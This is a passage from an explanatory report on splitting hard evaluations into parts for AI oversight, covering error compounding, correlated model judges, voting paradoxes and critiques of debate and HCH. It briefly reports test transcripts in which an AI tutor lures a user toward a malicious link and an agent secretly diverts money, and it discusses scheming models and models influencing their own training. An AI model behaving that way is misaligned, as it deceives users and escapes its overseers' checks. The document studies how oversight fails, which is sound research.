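|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that people can look up | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
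| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Puzzles and mixed reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Possible deception by an AI | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Overall, dividing the subtasks produced fewer right answers than people or the model got alone. The shortfall came entirely from the transcript questions. On the other 105 questions, dividing the subtasks produced 36 right answers, compared with 34 for people alone and 32 for the model alone, although differences this small could easily be due to chance.

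The factual questions are the best case for splitting. Many required several separate facts, such as who took up a post in the year of some other event. The model often had low confidence in one particular fact, which a participant could look up without the rest of the question. Nearly half of the subtasks went to people.

For the stories, the improvement over unassisted participants seems to come mainly from letting the model do the reading, although Xu and colleagues credit the split with directing attention to the relevant passages. People were given only 0.5 per cent of the story subtasks, and the divided method got the same number of questions right as the model did alone.

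In the science questions, several constraints had to hold at once. The model sometimes answered every subtask with a confidence of 0.9 or more, so no participant had to step in, but the final answer was still wrong. The correct option was always listed first, which may have helped people and the model when they guessed, though the researchers doubt it made much difference.

Splitting failed on the transcripts for a simpler reason. In one, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and how to keep cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It was confident about all 14, so a person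 had no reason to check them.

In these cases the first split dropped the root question, and no evaluator further down could restore it. Yang and colleagues list this as a general risk when a model does the splitting, since the model may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones. They also describe a compromise in which people write the outline and the model fills in the details. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar for the transcripts, which is to instruct the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour.

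The results don't support the idea that more pieces are better. The factual questions had the fewest subtasks, about five each, and the transcripts about the agents' hidden sabotage had the most, about 13. The kinds of question differ too much for this to show that finer splitting made the results worse. A fair test would split the same questions both coarsely and finely.

Selective use of the divided answers avoided most of the harm. When a confidence-based rule chose between the divided answer and the model's own, the combination got 48 of the 122 questions right, two more than the model alone. This and the other combinations were significantly better than the model in an analysis of individual responses, but not in an analysis of majority answers.

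Another group of participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, instead of subtasks. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, 61 per cent of participants adopted its suggestion.

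People working on subtasks did not show this pattern. Xu and colleagues think this is because these participants couldn't see the model's answers. But that explanation is doubtful, because Xu and colleagues elsewhere describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answer to every subtask.

The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done better on the science questions. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and stronger ones have since come out. A stronger model would probably split some questions better, but it would also make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

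### Specialists who can only rule things out

When a question crosses several fields, each specialist knows only part of what is needed to answer it. In 2025, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama proposed partitioned human supervision, in which each specialist rules out only the answers that their own field lets them judge.

A calculation shows how "no" answers can measure a model's accuracy. Suppose an animal hospital has ten departments, and a model decides which one each sick dog needs. A skin specialist can tell that a dog's illness is not a skin disease without knowing what it is. The hospital sends each of 1,000 dogs to one randomly chosen specialist. In about 100 cases the specialist will say that the case is theirs, and in about 900 that it isn't.

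Now suppose that in 20 of those 900 cases, the specialist has ruled out the department that the model chose, so the model is definitely wrong. When the model is wrong, a specialist drawn from the nine wrong departments has a one in nine chance of being from the one it picked. From the 20 detected errors, we can therefore estimate that the model made about 180 errors in all and was right about 80 per cent of the time.

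Nobody had to diagnose the 900 dogs, but the estimate is rough. At this error rate, the hospital would need about 11 times as many "no" answers as full diagnoses to get the same precision. It also wouldn't know which dogs the other 160 errors involved. These limits are acceptable when deciding whether to buy the model, but not when treating a particular dog.

The calculation also assumes that the specialists are always right about their own field and that each dog belongs in exactly one department. If a dog's heart medicine is damaging its kidneys, each specialist might reasonably say that the case belongs to somebody else, just as the evaluators of the practice's network each passed a device that was safe only under certain conditions.

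### Agreement, accuracy and time

A study of splitting can measure whether evaluators agree on the parts, whether the final verdict is right, or how much time the method saves. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. The o3-mini judge's score of 0.83 measures agreement on leaves, and the 36 right answers out of 122 measure performance on the whole task. A judge could agree with experts on nearly every leaf of a rubric that omits the most important criterion, and still reach the wrong verdict.

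A model judge can save a lot of expert time. Starace and colleagues estimate that the o3-mini judge costs 66 dollars per attempt, while grading all 646 attempts in their experiments by hand would have taken nearly 13,000 hours, even at 20 hours each. The several weeks spent on each rubric seem reasonable at that scale, but they wouldn't for someone with a single replication to check.

People took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Because the tasks were so much shorter, Wu and colleagues could collect training data on far more books than anybody could have read in full. To rate the final summaries, however, people still had to read whole books, which took about 960 hours for 40 books with two readers each.

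## How do errors and uncertainties in the parts combine?

Evaluators get some leaves wrong. For example, the model that graded research replications disagreed with human graders on about one leaf in six. How much these errors affect the verdict on the root question depends on the number of leaves, the recombination rule, and whether the errors tend to occur together. The easiest case to calculate is when evaluators err independently of each other.

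### Longer arguments under the weakest-link rule

If evaluators wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound steps, a sound four-step argument passes under the weakest-link rule 81 per cent of the time, because they must accept all four steps (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). A sound 40-step argument passes 13 per cent of the time. If the finance office rejected every expense report with a failed line, and its clerks made mistakes at the same rate, a flawless 900-line report would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of passing.

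In the simplest case, a long argument that passes is not especially trustworthy, so a supervisor has less reason to put up with this. Suppose a false argument has exactly one bad step, and evaluators miss that step 40 per cent of the time.

| Steps | Sound argument passes | False argument passes | How far a pass favours the sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 34% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 25% | 2.4 to 1 |
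| 40 | 13% | 5% | 2.4 to 1 |

The last column doesn't change because the two arguments differ in only one step. Each extra sound step lowers both pass rates by the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 0.95 divided by 0.4. If half of all arguments are sound, about 70 per cent of those that pass are sound. If only one in ten is sound, the figure is 21 per cent, however long the arguments are.

Rejections become less informative as the argument grows. With four steps, a false argument is 3.5 times as likely to fail as a sound one. With 40 steps, it is only 1.1 times as likely, because almost all arguments of that length fail, including sound ones.

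Splitting can still make a pass more informative if it makes the steps easier to judge. If dividing four steps into 40 meant that evaluators missed the bad step only 10 per cent of the time, a pass would favour the sound argument by 9.5 to 1. But a sound argument would keep its 81 per cent chance of passing only if wrong rejections also fell tenfold, to about 0.5 per cent of sound steps. Ought's evaluators wrongly rejected sound steps far more often than that. The results varied a good deal with the settings, but with one plausible choice half of the true claims passed, and their arguments had about four steps each. If the mistakes were independent, the evaluators wrongly rejected about 16 per cent of sound steps. At that rate, a sound 40-step argument would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

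False arguments are easier to catch when they contain several bad steps. A sound argument is 5.6 times as likely to pass the check as a false one with two bad steps. However, someone deliberately defending a false claim has good reason to include only one bad step.

### Asking several people about each step

One remedy is to ask more people. If three judges each wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound steps and the majority decides, they reject a sound step only when at least two of them err, which happens about 0.7 per cent of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007). The table shows the effect on a 40-step argument, again with one bad step that each judge has a 40 per cent chance of missing.

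| Judges per step | Sound step rejected | Bad step missed | Sound 40-step argument passes | How far a pass favours the sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 40% | 13% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Three, majority decides | 0.7% | 35% | 75% | 2.8 to 1 |
| Five, majority decides | 0.1% | 32% | 95% | 3.1 to 1 |
| Three, all must accept | 14% | 6% | 0.2% | 13 to 1 |

Majority voting makes it much less likely that a sound argument is wrongly rejected, but it requires 120 or 200 judgements instead of 40. It is much less effective at catching a flawed step. A judge who misses a flaw 40 per cent of the time is only slightly better than a coin toss, and combining three such judges doesn't help much. If each judge missed the flaw 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three would miss it 65 per cent of the time, which is worse than using one judge.

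Requiring all three judges to accept makes a pass far more informative, but almost nothing passes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, trace this trade-off to the economists Sah and Stiglitz. In their tests, they chose the number of required votes according to how harmful each kind of mistake was, which reduced the average loss by about 13 per cent compared with simple majorities.

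All these figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. But a 40 per cent miss rate could mean that every judge misses the same four bad steps in ten and catches the other six. In that case a majority vote also misses 40 per cent, however many judges there are. The false claim about high-school activists was probably close to this case, because every evaluator who judged it had the same two quotations and lacked the same context.

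### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked extremely well on at least one very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, language models working alone had usually managed five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

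The team gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next call. It made all the moves without a mistake.

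If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first with this probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

If one vote in a thousand is wrong and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so a million steps have about a 99.9 per cent chance of all being right. The required lead grows slowly as the task gets longer. Even if 5 per cent of votes were wrong, a lead of six would give about a 98 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle without an error.

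The puzzle suited this method in several ways. Every question included the strategy, so each step had one right answer and the model only had to follow instructions. The steps were similar enough that the team could estimate the error rate from a sample before paying for the full run. A program could compare answers exactly, without deciding whether two differently worded verdicts meant the same thing. Most importantly, the errors were close to independent. When the team ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong both times.

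The system also discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that these tended to come from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the errors that voting may fail to correct.

Even so, step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published samples of both wrong answers, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of one peg for the disk at the top, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. The two answers then recorded the new position differently, so the system counted their votes separately. That may have been lucky, since a single wrong answer would have collected all those votes.

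Few evaluations are this convenient. Nobody has a two-sentence strategy for deciding whether a network is secure, and two people who find a booking server "acceptable" may have accepted it on different conditions. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested the execution of a known plan and left the harder job of devising one for later. They did also let agents propose and vote on ways to split up the multiplication of long numbers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. This is promising, but multiplication, too, has exact answers.

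### When judges share their mistakes

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of them is not a cheap source of independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed even more often when they were wrong, including models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of this, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

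*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how such agreement affects a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

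A standard formula turns the average correlation *r* between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation (*r*) of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. As the number of judges (*n*) grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Limiting the panel to one model per company didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

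Judges can be wrong even when they all agree, which is when a supervisor would naturally feel safest. The nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Li and Hai show that unanimity can even count somewhat against a proposal. If judges share mistakes more strongly on bad cases than on good ones, full agreement may be a sign of a shared mistake.

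Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the same material. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the majority of human annotators also defined the right answers. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. However, the panel of models was also worth only about two votes on a test with fixed right answers, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

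Voting lost information in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but no rule based only on the votes could identify which answer was right. Kohli similarly found that the stable methods among more sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

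Repeating the question to one model usually helps even less. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers that might be popular misconceptions. Taking the majority of three samples from the same model reduced the average loss by only 0.001, on a scale where approving everything scores 1 if both kinds of mistake count equally. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried varying the instructions so that different attempts at competition mathematics followed different strategies, but this didn't help either.

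More judges can't remove the shared part of an error. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a short proof that the share of judges who are right keeps varying from case to case, however many judges there are, as long as their errors stay correlated. Li and Hai calculate the error that remains when an unlimited number of similar judges vote:

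Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here *p* is the accuracy of one judge, ρ is the correlation between the judges' underlying scores (a different scale from Kohli's), and Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Pairs of openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, a panel of unlimited size whose judges each err 5 per cent of the time still errs 1.7 per cent of the time. A sound 40-step argument would pass such a panel only about half the time, whereas it would pass a panel of just three independent judges three-quarters of the time.

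Evaluators can also make the same errors as whoever produced the work. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overestimated their accuracy, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In Sumner's port of Bun, copies of Claude reviewed code that other copies had written, so they could have missed errors for the same reason, although his test suite provided a check that didn't depend on the model.

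### A verdict that no judge would give

Majority voting on the parts can also cause trouble when nobody has misapplied any rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use an example from legal scholarship. A court has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The three judges vote like this:

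| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court as a whole accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. The defendant loses if the judges vote on the premises and apply the law to the results, but wins if they vote directly on liability.

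The conflict can be even sharper with three premises. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though a two-to-one majority accepts each point.

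A split evaluation normally works from the premises, because the evaluators see only the leaves and a rule supplies the conclusion. It could therefore approve a network that every evaluator would have rejected after seeing all the evidence. Nobody would notice the conflict, because nobody asked the evaluators the root question.

It would be nice to have a voting method that avoids this, but List and Pettit prove that no method can meet all of the following conditions:

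- It works for any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent.
- It treats all the voters alike.
- It treats all the questions alike, and decides each one only from the votes on that question.
- Its verdicts are always complete, consistent with one another, and include everything that follows from them.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who vote on two claims, on whether both are true, and on whether at least one is false. A group can avoid the theorem's result only by giving up one of the conditions.

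Voting on the premises gives up the third condition, since the conclusion no longer depends on the votes about it, but it is often a sensible choice. Suppose each of three judges is right about each premise 80 per cent of the time, independently. If the defendant is liable, premise voting finds him liable 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 70 per cent of the time. If there was a contract but he didn't break it, premise voting wrongly finds him liable 9 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 7 per cent of the time. So premise voting is better at recognising sound cases but slightly worse at stopping bad ones, and for a network, letting a bad case through is the more dangerous mistake.

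People may also disagree about which claims are the premises. Someone convinced that the defendant isn't liable may therefore doubt the contract. An engineer who has just watched a tester retrieve a client record should likewise doubt a stack of reports saying that every device is safe.

Another way to avoid inconsistent verdicts is to require a larger majority and leave questions that fall short of it undecided. List's result guarantees consistent verdicts on *k* questions if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters must agree. The contract case therefore needs more than two-thirds, so a court of three has to be unanimous. An argument with 40 steps and a conclusion needs nearly 98 per cent, and most panels would decide very few questions. A group can also appoint one person to decide, but that doesn't help if the work is too big for one person. Discussion might bring the voters' views close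 enough to remove the conflict, but a group can't count on that.

### What ten probabilities leave open

List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgements. An evaluator who is unsure can instead give a probability for each claim, but combining these probabilities by multiplying them is correct only if the claims are independent.

Suppose the veterinary practice's reviewers list ten routes to the client records and are 95 per cent sure that each one is closed. If the routes are independent, the chance that all ten are closed is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If they aren't independent, the chance can be higher or lower. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of the network, with each route open in five of them. If all ten routes are open in the same five versions, perhaps because they depend on the same router setting, the network is safe in the other 95. If no two routes are open in the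 same version, 50 versions have an open route and the network is safe in only the other 50.

If ten claims each have a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. The upper limit is the probability of the least likely claim. The lower limit is 100 per cent minus the sum of the claims' chances of being false, with a minimum of zero. For 20 such claims, the range is zero to 95 per cent. Better calibrated evaluators wouldn't narrow the range, because the missing information is how the claims relate to one another.

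Checking the claims in pairs may not be enough either. For example, three claims could be made about tosses of two fair coins: the first coin landed heads, the second coin landed heads, and the coins landed differently. Each claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and any two are independent. Multiplying the three chances gives one in eight, but the claims can never all be true. The flaw at the veterinary practice had the same form, with three devices that looked safe in any pair.

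### Ten tests that share an assumption

In the example of the ten routes, a shared cause lowered the overall risk of failure because every route had to be closed and the failures overlapped, but it raises that risk when several pieces of evidence are supposed to back each other up.

Suppose ten tests look for the same serious flaw, and each misses it 30 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006). Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and none can detect the flaw if the assumption is wrong. Then all ten will miss the flaw at least 5 per cent of the time. Each test may still have a miss rate of 30 per cent, so someone who examined the tests one at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

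If the chance of the flaw was 10 per cent before testing, and a system without the flaw always passes, ten passes reduce that chance to about one in 1.5 million when the tests are independent. When the tests share the assumption, the chance is still at least about one in 180, and another ten tests of the same kind would hardly change it. One test that didn't need the assumption would cut the 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent, even if it missed the flaw 30 per cent of the time.

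Bowkis and colleagues base their case against existing oversight protocols on this kind of problem. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe to release. The root question is how likely that model is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Ten papers might each accurately report evidence that it isn't. But if all ten assume the same wrong theory of how such models behave, the overall assessment will be far too confident.

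They name three sources of correlation: the agents share training data, training methods and often the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), human reviewers share biases, and different pieces of research share methods and concepts. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others are unknown, and the links can change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

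Because of these correlations, they object to the simple way most protocols recombine answers. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a deductive argument, which fails if one step is false. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and the Fréchet example shows why the probabilities alone don't determine the result. A protocol could therefore turn correct answers into a wrong verdict even when run according to its rules. A further difficulty is that some of the subtasks still need judgement.

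That seems right, but it may be a little unfair to debate. Bob can point out that all ten papers depend on one theory, and he has a good motive to do so. The difficulty is that the judge must then decide how likely the theory is to be wrong and how much that should change the verdict. No leaf contains the answer, and a small change in the judge's estimates can matter a lot unless the argument is stable enough that small errors don't change the conclusion, as some later debate protocols require. Bowkis and colleagues also argue from examples and report no experiments. The panel studies support their worry that models share errors, though those studies used short questions with known answers.

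### Mapping the links or reducing the evidence

One remedy they mention, from work on safety cases for engineered systems, is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each claim is a point and arrows run from causes to their effects. Each point has a table that gives the claim's probability for every combination of its causes. For the ten tests, the diagram would have one point for the shared assumption and an arrow from it to each test.

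The diagram greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Describing every possible relationship among ten yes-or-no claims takes 1,023 separate probabilities, and for 40 claims it takes about a trillion. If one assumption accounts for all the links among ten tests, 21 are enough: one for the assumption, and two for each test, covering the cases where the assumption holds and where it doesn't.

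Somebody still has to know about the assumption and add it to the diagram. Otherwise the diagram shows ten independent tests and gives the six-in-a-million answer, much as an attack tree treats a missing attack as impossible. The probabilities also need a source. Lowering the chance that the assumption fails from 5 per cent to 1 per cent cuts the risk to about a fifth, but there may be no data to choose between the two figures.

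Correlations between errors are easier to estimate when the right answers are available. Li and Hai measured how often their models erred together on half of the items and used this to predict the losses of panels on the other half. Their predictions accounted for 97 per cent of the variation, compared with 84 per cent when they assumed independence. A bank that checks thousands of similar documents could do the same, but this isn't possible for a safety assessment of a new kind of model, because the right answers would come only after release.

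A second approach is to rely on less evidence. An agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, so that people have fewer links to think about. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people must then trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. If the agent picks three papers that share an assumption, the smaller set is no safer than the large one, even though it looks simpler.

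They also propose "compactification", in which an agent periodically produces a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of work. A separate agent reads only these studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions earn a higher score. People could check a handful of studies much more carefully than thousands. But the score depends on agreement with the original papers, so if those papers share a mistake, a high-scoring compactification will probably repeat it. New experiments might expose the mistake, but the score gives an agent no incentive to design experiments that would.

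Neither proposal has been tested for this purpose yet. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with sets of linked events whose outcomes are known or soon will be, and testing whether agents can forecast the combinations as well as the individual events.

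## Which tasks resist being split, and can anyone tell in advance?

The calculations about combined errors start from a task that has already been split. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that people are bad at splitting most hard problems. He was deliberately one-sided and said his considered opinion was usually kinder. Much of his evidence comes from companies and public offices, so many readers can compare it with their own experience.

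### Evidence from ordinary organisations

Wentworth compares HCH, an imagined team of people who pass questions to copies of themselves, to an endless bureaucracy. Its defenders say that everyone in HCH would be trying to help, whereas real officials play politics. Wentworth answers that most real officials are also decent people trying to help, but their organisations still work badly. He argues that good coordination and clean boundaries between jobs are scarce. He also compares debate to a jury trial too long for any juror to follow, and he doesn't think juries are known for their accuracy.

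One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. A business owner knows what she wants from it but knows little law, and her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. Wentworth expects an owner with legal training to write a much better contract than the two of them would, though the contracts would be equally good if the pair could combine their knowledge well. He has seen the same advantage in product designers who can also write code. People have had this problem for centuries, with a lot of money at stake, and he thinks they still have no good general solution.

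He offers no measurements. One reader suggested that the difficulty may come from how little two human brains can communicate to each other. Copies of a model might have less trouble communicating.

Wentworth agrees that some problems split well, such as running a production line or making goods that many competing firms sell in interchangeable form. He is also more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But supervising AI through decomposition requires people to split a problem, then split each of its subproblems, and so on. If people can't split one of those subproblems without missing something crucial, that may spoil the whole result. If each subproblem independently has a 99 per cent chance of splitting cleanly, the chance that all of them do is 37 per cent in a tree of 100 subproblems and about one in 23,000 in a tree of 1,000.

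This argument is strong, but a question that can't be split is not a problem if one person can answer it whole. The finance office could have an accountant spend a week on such a line of the expense report. The scheme fails only if a question can't be split, is too big for one person, and can't be avoided by reaching the answer another way.

Finding good splits has been difficult in practice too. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) describes the ways of linking language model calls as "a seemingly intractable design space" and draws on crowdsourcing, where people had already met a similar problem. About 30 per cent of crowd workers' output was low quality, and small changes in the instructions altered their answers, so researchers developed a variety of structured workflows. This variety fits Wentworth's view that people can split particular kinds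 of work but have no general method.

### Would copies of one person do better?

Wei Dai, replying to Wentworth, thought the comparison with organisations missed an important reason they fail, which is that their members want different things. Economists' models of inefficient markets and firms assume such differences, and most of the inefficiency in the models disappears without them. Copies of one person would share the same goals, so they would have no reason to take credit for one another's work. They would also supply unlimited free labour, so slow and detailed coordination might not matter much. Dai is still sceptical of HCH overall, partly for other reasons.

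Wentworth replied that organisations also struggle because information is hard to get. When a project goes wrong, people who trust each other may still be unable to tell which part caused the failure. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side, and they had plenty of coordination problems.

Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they often spent hours a week negotiating what each of them could do. Then they agreed that anyone could go out as they liked, as long as they estimated their chance of catching covid and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance. After that they spent far less time negotiating, because nobody had to explain how much an outing mattered to them.

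The housemates wanted somewhat different things, so the example doesn't fully answer Dai. For evaluations, though, Wentworth's point about information seems more important. The evaluators of the veterinary practice's network had no conflict of interest, but they still passed it because none of them knew what the others had assumed.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out further differences between a company and a team of copies. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, but a team of copies has to work them out only once, so its procedures can be far more elaborate. The team could also be enormous. If each question leads to two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰. We may learn little about a tree of that size from experience with small human teams.

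Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and said testing them on people should be a high priority. He found the argument about size much less convincing. Bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he thought anyone could defend almost any proposal by hoping that a trend would reverse at some huge scale.

Some readers drew the opposite lesson from companies, since groups plainly achieve things that individuals can't. One believed that the value of startups backed by the investor Y Combinator rises roughly in proportion to their headcount. Wentworth suspected that success leads to hiring, and recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He also said the examples didn't address his question. In a company of 100, a few people who understand the whole product may do the hardest part, whereas decomposition requires the group to succeed without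 anyone doing a large share.

One programmer guessed from a handful of projects that output grows with the square root of a team's size, so 100 people would produce only ten times as much as one person. That would be poor value for an employer, but it might be worthwhile for someone who can run copies of a model cheaply.

### How a persuasive mistake could reach the top

Wentworth also worried about what people in a large tree would pass on. Someone near the bottom might ignore the question they received and instead send up an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is wrong but gripping, the person above may forward it, and so may the next. In an exponentially large tree, this could happen many times. People would have to choose which messages to forward, and even if everyone meant well, the ones that reached the top could be extremely persuasive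 whether or not they were true.

Suppose 100 wrong messages start at the bottom, and a message succeeds only if four people in turn believe it. Ninety-nine are ordinary mistakes, which each reader has a 10 per cent chance of believing. The other is so persuasive that each reader has a 90 per cent chance of believing it. The persuasive message has a 66 per cent chance of convincing all four readers (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), while the chance that any of the 99 ordinary mistakes does so is about 1 per cent. Adding readers therefore removes ordinary mistakes much more reliably than it removes the mistake people are worst at recognising.

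A reader asked whether experiments would help, since a tree of people who never test their beliefs seems especially vulnerable. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if people in the tree could run experiments. He also thought copies of himself would watch out for persuasive nonsense, but he didn't put much trust in this because most people probably believe the same about themselves and most are probably wrong.

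An evaluation can also restrict what people send upwards. A clerk who can only tick or cross a box can't send an argument to the head of the finance office. But the veterinary practice's evaluators needed more than a box, because their verdicts depended on conditions that the form didn't record. If they had space to write conditions, they could also use it to persuade the reader. The coordinator could reduce that risk by having somebody who hasn't read the argument check each condition.

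### Understanding that has to build up in one mind

Some work needs one person to know many things at once. An engineer with long experience of design teams agreed with Wentworth and said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge largely overlaps. The engineer was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

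In one job, the engineer often sketched algorithms, studied the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what users needed. They weren't the best person for any of these tasks. But sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away once somebody realised that users needed something slightly different from what the team had thought.

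Christiano and colleagues hoped that people could split questions about long documents by looking things up as needed. This works well when people know what to look up. But a laser specialist who sees only the laser's specifications has little reason to look up the algorithm, because nothing in the specifications suggests that changing it would help.

Another critic of factored cognition explained the difficulty with a simple model. People ask better questions as they understand more, so each answer might increase their understanding by a fixed percentage, like compound interest. If a person in the tree has time for 20 questions and each answer adds 10 per cent, she ends with about 6.7 times her initial understanding (1.1²⁰). Someone who works alone for years might gain only 0.1 per cent from each question but ask 10,000 of them, and would end with about 22,000 times her initial understanding.

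The percentages are invented, and nobody can measure understanding on such a scale, but the model fits a familiar difference between problems. One good hint may be almost enough to solve an easy algebra exercise. But a newcomer who learns another fact about primes is hardly any closer to proving Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

A person working on one question in the tree could ask someone else which question to ask next. But she would first have to write down everything she had understood so far, and choosing the right question may take most of the effort. The critic learned this from writing a series of essays on the subject. Two early drafts answered the wrong questions, which the critic realised only after writing them.

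Debate avoids much of the problem because the debaters work out how to split the task, and the judge only has to follow the split. For example, one step in a university-level algebra proof is the claim that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. A judge who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing what the proof is about. The critic doubted that HCH could become superintelligent but gave an ideal form of debate about a 60 per cent chance of working.

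The example also suggests why mathematics splits well. Each step can list everything it depends on, so a checker needs no other context. Production lines have a similar advantage because a worker can fit a part of the right size without knowing how somebody else made it. Before splitting a task, a supervisor could therefore ask whether each piece can come with a complete written account of how it depends on the others.

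### Quality that belongs to the whole

Other tasks resist splitting because the quality of each part depends on the others. For this reason, crowd workers long struggled to write fiction. A change to one scene may require a new plot, and a new plot may spoil other scenes. The crowd-fiction project described earlier had workers return to the whole story between rounds of small tasks. In a field experiment, this produced better stories than a more common workflow of repeated improvements.

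Harm can work in the same way, since a series of requests can each look harmless while their combination is not.

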